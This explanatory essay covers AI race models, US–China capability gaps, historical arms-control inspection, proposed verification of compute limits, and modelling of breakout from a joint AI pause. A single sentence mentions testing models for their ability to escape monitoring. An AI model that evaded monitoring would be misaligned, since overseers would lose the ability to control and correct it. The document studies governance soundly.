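Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state i beats state j with probability

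e^(mk_i) / (e^(mk_i) + e^(mk_j))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 0, the outcome is pure luck. A state with a lead of 0.5 in k wins 62 per cent of the time when m is 1 and more than 99 per cent when m is 10.

When information is public, the rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and neglect safety to get in front. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is very decisive. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m, which measures decisiveness, is above 6. They also find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, because each side then relies partly on the other's caution.

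The models cover accidents with the technology and leave out war and negotiation. States in them choose their safety level only once, and nobody can measure m for a real technology with much confidence. More important for the historical cases, these states may lack information, but they are never misled by a boast like Khrushchev's or by a bad survey. The models are therefore better evidence about what happens when rivals learn the truth than when one of them is confidently wrong. A short lead gives the leader less to lose from an agreement, but if no agreement follows, learning how short the lead is may lead the rivals to take more risks.

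### Measuring the gap between American and Chinese AI

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American AI models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Other estimates could easily differ, because the measured gap depends on which models, skills and dates they cover. A Chinese developer may be closer on some tasks than on others. A comparison limited to open-weight models, which anyone can download, would also miss any stronger model that a Chinese company keeps on its own computers.

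Release dates also affect the result. A common way to turn scores into months is to measure how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current score. If the leader reached a score in January and the follower matches it in June, the gap is five months. If the follower then releases nothing until December, the measured gap grows to 11 months, even if its laboratories have made steady progress.

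Released models also don't show everything each country has. Suppose American companies finish their models six months before release and Chinese companies only one month before. A seven-month gap between released models would then mean a twelve-month gap between finished ones. If Chinese companies held their models back longer than American companies did, the true gap would be smaller than it looked.

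The gap between governments may differ from the gap between their companies' best models. A government may lack full access to those models, be slow to use them, or have stolen a rival's. Test scores also don't show how many copies of a model a country has the compute to run, which could matter more in a conflict than a few months' difference in quality. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so rivals are likely to judge the balance of power differently. Gordin sees the same problems in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Companies keep the relevant facts secret, and forecasters often don't say exactly what they are predicting.

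### Whether it is a race at all

Some critics think the belief in a race is itself mistaken. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that a race needs a finish line and that AI development has none. They also think AI knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader's progress also advances its rivals. For example, in September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

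Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because these technologies depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. A lead in compute might therefore last longer than a lead in models. They also consider whether AI might improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes permanent, but they expect limits on hardware and electricity to slow it down. Much of the disagreement is about whether being a few months ahead could be decisive. If so, even a lead that rivals can soon copy is valuable. Otherwise, the leader gives up little by accepting limits.

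A related criticism is that Americans have misread China's aims. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies used the Chinese threat to argue for government contracts and lighter regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's main AI plan focuses on using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI. Its latest five-year plan mentions AGI only cautiously, and the government has not pooled the country's compute in one large project.

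This evidence is useful but limited. The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, and a government's published plans might not reveal a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues conclude only that China does not *yet* appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

A false belief that a race is under way could still start one, because each side would see the other's response as proof of hostile intent. In 2025, the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference then taking place in Shanghai said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

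## Inspection: what must be seen and what it gives away

Inspectors on the ground could have settled many of these disputes about who was ahead, but states have rarely let them in. Coe and Vaynman think this reluctance is the main reason arms control is so rare. A visit that proves a state is keeping its promises may also show an enemy where to strike or how weak the state is. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

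### When a deal is possible

Coe and Vaynman model two states bargaining over a dispute. State B can build up its arms. State A wants to prevent this, and can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming in turn. B also decides whether to cooperate with monitoring. If it does, A is more likely to notice any arming than with its own intelligence alone.

Without a deal B arms, and A either tolerates this or starts an arms race or a war. A deal avoids these costs, and A can use the savings to reward B for not arming. B will keep the deal only if the reward it risks losing outweighs the temptation to cheat:

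δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, k is what the attempt costs, and τ is the chance that A detects it. S is the largest reward A can offer, G is what B gains from the new arms compared with being caught and punished, and δ is how much the next period counts compared with this one.

The faster a state can arm, the more closely its rival has to watch it. Suppose S is 30, G is 100, k is 1 and δ is close to 1. If B has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, A needs at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting the attempt. If B's chance is 20 per cent, A needs at least 54 per cent.

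If A's own intelligence is good enough, B does not have to admit inspectors. Otherwise B must let them in, but A must not learn so much from inspection that it would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. Suppose B can safely allow A at most a 40 per cent chance of detecting a violation. If A needs at least a 22 per cent chance, any level of inspection that gives it between 22 and 40 per cent works. If A needs 54 per cent, no deal is possible.

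If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however quickly B could arm. A would see any cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. In practice, the weapons that states want to limit are often kept near other secrets, so inspections that detect cheating can also expose those secrets. This trade-off is worst when inspectors must look for something small, quickly made or easily mistaken for civilian equipment, and when the army owns the sites.

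The model also assumes that the two states can divide the savings however they like, which leaves out much of the bargaining difficulty that a lead causes. It shows how inspection alone can prevent a deal, but not that inspection is the only obstacle.

### Iraq and the powers between the wars

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure that Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, although Saddam Hussein planned to resume them once sanctions ended. He still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end the programmes, which were still suspended.

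Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute Iraq's obstruction of inspections to Saddam's fear of being overthrown. The United States was supporting plots against him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with the plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these, and captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger.

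American officials generally took the refusals as evidence of guilt. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected, so officials were not reassured when inspectors found nothing. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war. That goes further than their evidence, because it assumes that Washington would have left a disarmed Saddam in power, even though it was trying to remove him. The evidence that he feared the inspectors is much stronger.

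Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one "from one source or another". The naval treaties therefore needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. A country could also expand its army quickly through conscription.

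Inspection could have dealt with these problems. Allied officers supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and even the French admitted that it worked. But Germany had lost the war and had little choice. Britain refused to be inspected because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it relied on other countries not knowing this. Ministers feared that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. The United States worried that inspectors would tell Japan too much about American defences in the Philippines.

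### Why secrecy matters more to the weaker side

In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The proposal, known as Open Skies, set the same terms for both countries, but the Soviet Union would have revealed more. Soviet officials could already learn a great deal about the United States from maps, newspapers and congressional hearings, while Americans knew little about Soviet bases and factories. The Soviet government rejected the proposal as spying.

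The same information can also be more dangerous to the side with fewer weapons. Suppose the leader has 200 missiles, the follower has 20, and inspection reveals where all of them are. The leader can aim several missiles at each of the follower's and hope to destroy them all. If the follower attacks and each of its missiles destroys one of the leader's, the leader still has 180. Before the inspection, hiding its missiles gave the follower some of the protection that the leader gets from having more.

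American analysts understood this. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1963 paper prepared for the US arms control agency, which identified the main Soviet objection to inspectors as military, because access to Soviet territory could give the Americans more targets and make an attack on Soviet weapons more effective. In 1959 the Soviet Union had described a "contradiction" between admitting inspectors and protecting national security before disarmament was complete. It proposed expanding inspection as disarmament progressed. That would have protected Soviet secrets in the early stages but left the Americans less able to check what remained.

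The Soviet Union did not reject inspectors everywhere. It accepted them in Antarctica in 1959, where they posed no threat to its military secrets.

The United States, though ahead, also had secrets to protect. In 1951 the CIA thought the United States would learn more from general inspections because Soviet society was closed, but that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research. American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections their own government would not have accepted, expecting Moscow to refuse and take the blame. The record of Soviet objections may therefore make the United States look more willing to accept inspection than it was.

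### What satellites changed

The United States photographed Soviet territory without permission, from U-2 aircraft starting in 1956 and from satellites starting in 1960. Satellites let it count missile silos without sending inspectors, who could have seen more.

Coe and Vaynman test the effect by comparing the failed freeze proposal of 1964 with the SALT I agreements of 1972. In 1964 the United States wanted extensive inspections on Soviet soil, but its officials privately decided that they could not accept similar inspections of American missile factories. By the time of SALT I they trusted satellites enough to drop the demand. The negotiators then had to limit things that satellites could see, so they capped silos and submarines rather than the missiles themselves, which satellites could not reliably count.

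This comparison does not isolate the effect of satellites. American satellites had been returning photographs for more than three years when President Johnson proposed the freeze, so the difference by 1972 was how well they worked. The Soviet Union had also caught up in long-range missiles by then, so a cap would no longer keep it behind. Better monitoring probably made SALT I easier to reach, but the agreement may also have depended on rough parity.

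Satellites were less useful for monitoring mobile missiles, which could move at night. When talks on intermediate-range missiles began in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections of missile-related sites "anytime, anywhere". It later had to consider what Soviet inspectors could do with the same right. American officials nicknamed the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have asked to see a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA advised dropping inspections altogether.

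One obstacle to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different dimensions. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage without opening the missile's canister. Inspectors learned from the scan which missile was leaving and little else. The treaty combined this scanner with several kinds of on-site inspection.

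Soviet political leaders had also decided that much of their military secrecy protected the army from embarrassment rather than attack. When the head of the General Staff objected in 1986 that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet forces were, they overruled him.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

The X-ray scanner worked because the banned missile was measurably different from the permitted one. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe consider harder cases, asking how easily an observer can tell a technology's civilian and military uses apart and how far it has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. Control is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses are similar, and when the technology is widespread they have to visit many places, where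 they will see many unrelated secrets.

Limiting an earlier or broader activity can make inspection easier, as the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants proposed for uranium mining. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs requires inspectors to watch a few large plants. If states could produce the material but not turn it into weapons, inspectors would have to search military bases for a small, quick operation that looks like ordinary explosives testing. But a broad ban can be too damaging. Banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles would have limited the interwar powers' mechanised armies and been easy to check, but it would have ruined their economies.

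The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a compromise of this kind. Inspectors thoroughly monitored reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics saw this as a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that access to the bases could have revealed targets to the United States, so Iran might have refused a stricter deal.

AI does badly on both of Vaynman and Volpe's tests. The chips that run a finished model for customers can also train a more powerful one, and data centres serve a large part of the economy. But only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and the largest training runs need thousands of them.

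### What inspectors of an AI limit would check

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to dangerous AI development. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would need neither.

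Inspectors would first have to find the chips. New ones are easier to track because so few factories make them. For existing chips, Scher and colleagues would combine company reports, supply records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and on-site inspections. They think voluntary declarations would not be enough, because each government would assume the other was hiding chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to keep track of chips after that. Inspectors could count them and install cameras, or the chips could report their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second would show that a chip was within 150 kilometres of the server. But each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone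 who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

The next step would be to decide which sites to watch. The draft agreement would ban groups of more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its maximum, 16 of them would need around four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But 16 such groups working together could do it in three months, if linking them over the internet did not slow them down. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in such distributed training may force inspectors to monitor quite small sites.

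Inspectors would then have to establish what the chips were doing. A data centre could log every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check the log. The data centre would also have to show that the unverified time was too short for a banned training run. This standard is hard to meet. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verified 95 per cent of them, the rest would still be enough for about 6.5 × 10²³ operations, so the unverified time from two months could hide a banned run.

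Another option is to limit the connections between chips. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast links within the group and very slow links to the outside. The groups could still send text to users, but they could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data needed to train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to the company's code, so this method protects secrets much as the missile scanner does.

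More advanced safeguards would put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could take snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and control which other chips the AI chip connected to. A protective case could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

Inspectors might also need to test finished models and confirm that the models they tested are the ones in use. Under the draft agreement, they would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods and interview researchers to find out whether anyone was working on banned methods.

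The table shows how far these methods had developed when Scher and Thiergart assessed them in November 2024. The last column is partly inference.

| What inspectors check | Method | State of development | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Visits, counts and cameras | Usable immediately | Total compute and the location of data centres |
| Location from a distance | Signals between chips and known servers | Needs modified chips and better security | A rough location |
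| Past use of chips | Logs and sample reruns | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code, data and training methods |
| Ability to train large models | Limits on connections | Needs minor changes to existing technology | The layout of the site |
| Current use of chips | Secure processors | Proposed; one version might take under two years to design and test | Little, if the processor is secure |
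| Abilities of a model | Tests in a protected part of the chip | Basic versions close, but perhaps not safe from state hackers | The model itself, if security fails |
| Banned research | Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable, with strong precedents | Research methods |

Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they needed one very soon, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The vast majority of the verification methods they examined still needed years of research, so governments that wanted an agreement sooner would have to let inspectors see more.

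### What AI inspectors could take away

A recent outside review of one company suggests how sensitive this information is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

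Coe and Vaynman suggest a similar arrangement for states, in which a trusted third party sees everything but reports only whether each side is complying. METR could do this for a company that had invited it in. The United States and China would need an inspectorate that neither could infiltrate, and the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections to spy is a bad precedent.

Inspection would carry risks for both countries. It would expose the weakness of a state that had fewer chips than its rival believed. Britain feared inspection for a similar reason in the 1930s. A rival could also use a complete list of data centres to choose targets for an attack. *AI 2040*, a plan by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues to delay superintelligence until 2040, deliberately accepts this risk and calls the result "mutually assured compute destruction".

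In the early Cold War, secrecy protected the weaker side's forces from attack. In AI, the leader would worry mainly about revealing its training methods, which are part of its lead and which an inspector could remember and take home. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would risk leaking sensitive information and would give up the American lead.

### The challenge from better algorithms

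Limits on compute work only if powerful AI needs a lot of it. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cast doubt on that premise in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that better algorithms have dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute was used to train them.

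backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements based on verifying compute. If small amounts of compute can produce advanced models, a secret project needs fewer chips and is harder to find. A fixed limit also becomes weaker each year.

Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, in just over four years a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval under their draft, would match a run of 10²⁴ today. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, it would take two years. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

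The simplest reply is that 10²⁶ operations is still a lot of computing. It is 100 times the draft agreement's limit and would take 25,000 H100s about three months. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied to backslashN that Kaplan's figure covers most Claude models but perhaps not the strongest. He guessed that one of the strongest might have used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so even with a threefold improvement in algorithms, a rival would need 10²⁶ to match it. This suggests that a low enough limit could still work for some time, but a limit of 10²⁶ would have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026.

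Better algorithms may also help small projects less than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the efficiency gains it measured depended on the scale of training. The improvements that worked equally well at any scale gave less than a tenfold gain, or roughly 10 per cent of the total at 2023 levels of compute. If so, a secret project with few chips would miss most of the benefit. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that several important techniques also improved small models, and concluded that progress could continue under hardware controls. The first result relies on extrapolation and the second on experiments with small models, so neither settles how much a secret project could achieve with 2026 methods.

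A stronger reply is that researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any restriction on what goes into AI research requires monitoring compute, because a cheat could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

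This suggests limiting research compute as well as the size of training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute, have independent auditors check the disclosures, and then cap the share they spend on making AI more capable. In the paper's example, that share is 64 per cent without a cap. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates compute and says that it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

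The auditing would have to be very accurate. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen say that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. For a company with a million H100s, 6 per cent is 60,000 chips. If the company used all of those chips for a single hidden training run, it could reach 10²⁶ operations in less than six weeks. Auditors could therefore confirm that a company had cut its research substantially and still miss that it was training a frontier model.

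Governments could instead limit what models can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objected that this measure ignores later training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three Claude models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models and of their ability to escape monitoring. Changes in algorithms would affect such tests less, but inspectors would need access to the models and might discover a dangerous one only after it was trained.

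For this reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so inspectors could interview them and rely on whistleblowers. But inspectors would need to know enough about the latest methods to recognise forbidden work, and those methods are what the leading companies most want to hide.

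*AI 2040* would instead make all AI research public. Inspectors could then examine it without giving away a secret, but anyone with hidden chips could use the same discoveries. Another reply to backslashN concluded from Anthropic's figures that covert projects would be easier than the plan assumed, and that the pause could not last as long.

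## Secret breakout and the time left to respond

Catching a violation protects the other side only if that side still has time to respond. The response window is the period in which it can answer a breakout before the breakout becomes decisive. Suppose a country that cheats needs 12 months to gain a decisive advantage. If inspectors find the violation after seven months, the response window is five months. That is enough if the other side can restart its own programme in three months, but not if restarting takes six.

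Some violations stay hidden for years, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did, but good inspectors would solve only part of the problem. American officials recognised this in 1989 when they assessed START, a treaty on strategic weapons then under negotiation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) recounts how they separated the tasks of collecting information, judging how much any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

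Some work on AI agreements concentrates on detection. In *Part III* of a series on tamper-resistant AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain how to catch states that interfere with the chips, and mostly assume that retaliation would then deter them. They calculate that testing one finished chip in every thousand would give inspectors a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. A government would also need to know how soon the cheating state could use the chips and how long its own response would take.

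### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The nuclear test moratorium ended with a breakout that the United States detected immediately but took months to match. The moratorium began after scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work out how to monitor a test ban. The scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October, but the two sides never agreed on inspections, so the moratorium went ahead without any.

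The moratorium on nuclear testing rested on little more than statements of intent. The United States later ended its formal commitment but promised to give public notice before testing again. In January 1960 Khrushchev pledged that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western nations did, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. France tested its first bomb the next month, which, read literally, released him from the pledge. Even so, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested in 1959 or 1960.

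The moratorium covered explosions but not preparations for them. On 10 July 1961, Khrushchev told Soviet weapon scientists that testing would resume that autumn (Wellerstein, *An unearthly spectacle*, 2021). When Sakharov said more tests were unnecessary, Khrushchev angrily told him to leave politics to the politicians. American intelligence agencies thought the decision had probably come in late July and that the Soviet Union had been preparing its test sites for many months before that (CIA, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing*, 1961).

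Soviet designers then built the largest bomb in history in less than four months. They had a head start because they still had the huge casing of a bomb cancelled in the 1950s, and they used a design principle tested in February 1958. The bomb exploded on 30 October 1961 with a force of 50 megatons, or 50 million tons of TNT.

Moscow gave almost no warning. *Time* reported that the first explosion came 49 hours after Soviet radio broadcast the decision to test. More than 40 tests followed in about two months. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025) lists 59 Soviet tests and 10 American ones for all of 1961.

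President Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September 1961, and the first took place on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing. By then the United States had announced ten Soviet tests. Testing the largest weapons, and studying the effects of nuclear explosions on radar and communications, required explosions in the atmosphere. The United States did not begin atmospheric tests until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet test.

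Eight months turned out to be soon enough to respond. In its estimate, the CIA called it very unlikely that the tests of new designs could produce usable weapons within the next few months. In a March 1962 address, which the White House published as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said that the tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, but that its laboratories could spend the next two or three years exploiting the data. He feared that another Soviet series might change the balance if the West made no progress. Since he was justifying American tests, his admission that the first series had not been decisive is more convincing than his warning about another.

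The American lead in weapons held, which Wellerstein describes as many-fold, also gave the United States more time to respond to a violation, because a violator that starts far behind has to gain a great deal before the other side is in danger. In 1962 the United States carried out 96 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 79.

The experience still made American leaders less willing to accept a similar arrangement. Kennedy promised never to offer another uninspected moratorium. He also rejected suggestions to try one while keeping American test preparations constantly ready, saying the government had found this "impossible of execution". He argued that top scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never happen, and that large laboratories could not wait indefinitely for another country to break its word.

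After the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, the United States kept a programme called Readiness as a partial solution. It was meant to let the country carry out many atmospheric tests within 90 days of a Soviet violation. According to *the possibility of bigger bangs* (2021), engineers developed bomb casings, fuses and parachutes to which they could quickly add a nuclear device. The treaty probably made this easier by allowing underground tests, which gave the laboratories other work to do.

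### Catching a leader that has stopped

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much time a country would have to respond to a secret breakout from an AI pause. In Gan's model, a leader and a follower are progressing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader would need 18 months at full speed, and the follower is six months behind.

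The follower advances through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done, which economists call diffusion. If G is the gap in capability between them, the follower's monthly progress is

a + δG

Here a is the speed of its own research, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at this speed. If it starts at G₀, then after t months it is

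G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the time the follower needs to catch up:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The ratio u compares what the follower learns from the leader with what it discovers for itself at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the gap is 100 units, the follower's own research adds 3.4 units a month, and learning closes 13.2 per cent of the remaining gap each month. Then u is about 3.9, and T*, the time the follower needs to catch up, is about 12 months. The follower begins at 16.6 units a month, which would close the gap in six months if it kept up that speed, but it slows down because there is less left to copy. It closes 69 units in the first six months and the last 31 in the next six.

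A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead in time suggests, though how much longer is an assumption. Gan takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, and calculates what share of the follower's initial progress must come from learning from the leader for the two figures to be consistent. Nobody has measured the real share, but with constant research speeds it would have to be about 80 per cent. It would be 94 per cent if the lead were four months and 58 per cent if it were eight.

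The remaining results come from a fuller simulation in which compute grows and better AI speeds up research. Gan sets its values separately so that catching up still takes 12 months at the start.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the simulation, this takes only about 0.86 per cent of the leader's compute. But the gap still narrows, so the leader would have less time to respond if it later stopped altogether. If the leader devoted only 0.5 per cent of its compute to research, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

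### Pausing alone and pausing together

The simulation assumes that the leader alone has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it develops AI at full speed. Pauses reduce the danger because safety research continues while capabilities stand still. How much they reduce it depends heavily on whether the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other country's AI.

| | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both countries carry on to the end |
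|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

Under the more hopeful assumption, a joint pause of 12 months reduces the risk to 27 per cent, barely better than a unilateral halt of the same length. But a joint pause can last longer, because a leader that stops alone has to resume after 12 months or let the follower pass it. If both countries stopped, they could continue the pause for 36 months and reduce the risk to 2.3 per cent.

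Some forms of restraint by the leader alone are worse than racing. A monthly ceiling on risk reduces the danger from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 per cent if the follower is ignored, but raises the worldwide danger from 80 to 97 per cent. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which lets a less careful follower catch up.

### How much monitoring an agreement needs

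Both countries would gain from a long joint pause, but each might gain more by breaking it. Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving, plus 4 for complete control of the technology or 2 for an equal share. A country's payoff is this total multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, minus the burden of developing AI or of waiting.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Value if the country survives | Cost | Payoff |
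|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other side does not answer | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other side breaks out | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Without monitoring, both countries advance and get 1.0 when they could have had 2.5.

Monitoring changes the choice because inspectors may catch a breakout in time. Let m be the monthly rate at which inspectors would find a violation, and w the response window in months. The chance that they miss it during the window is e^(−mw). A country that escapes detection gets 3.2. If the inspectors catch it, the other side restarts and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the other side would get only 0.6 if it kept waiting.

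Cheating does not pay if

3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides and dividing by 2.2 gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2. Taking logarithms,

mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

Gan calls this number the temptation to break out. With a 12-month window, monitoring has to produce at least 0.383/12 = 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation.

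Monitoring also can't cost a country more than it gains from the agreement. In the example, monitoring that produces m findings a month costs each country 27m, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. Monitoring at that rate can deter a breakout only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to prevent cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

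The required monitoring is light because it only has to remove the expected gain from cheating. At the minimum rate, a country that broke out would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time. Success would leave it 0.7 better off than cooperating, and failure would leave it 1.5 worse off, so on average it would gain nothing. Even at the highest rate that both countries would fund, a breakout at the start of the pause would have a 51 per cent chance of success.

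Governments would probably want better odds than that before trusting an agreement with their survival. To cut the chance of a successful breakout to 10 per cent, monitoring would have to produce about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the maximum either country would pay for. The price of 27m also leaves out the risk that inspectors might take secrets home, and that risk would make intensive monitoring harder to accept.

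### Why the window shrinks during a pause

A joint pause freezes capabilities, but in Gan's model companies keep installing chips to serve their customers, and compute doubles every six months. After 24 months the visible gap between the two countries would be unchanged, but a country that began cheating then would have 16 times as much compute as at the start. Because research has diminishing returns, its own research would be only four times as fast, but this is enough to cut the follower's catch-up time by more than half.

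| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

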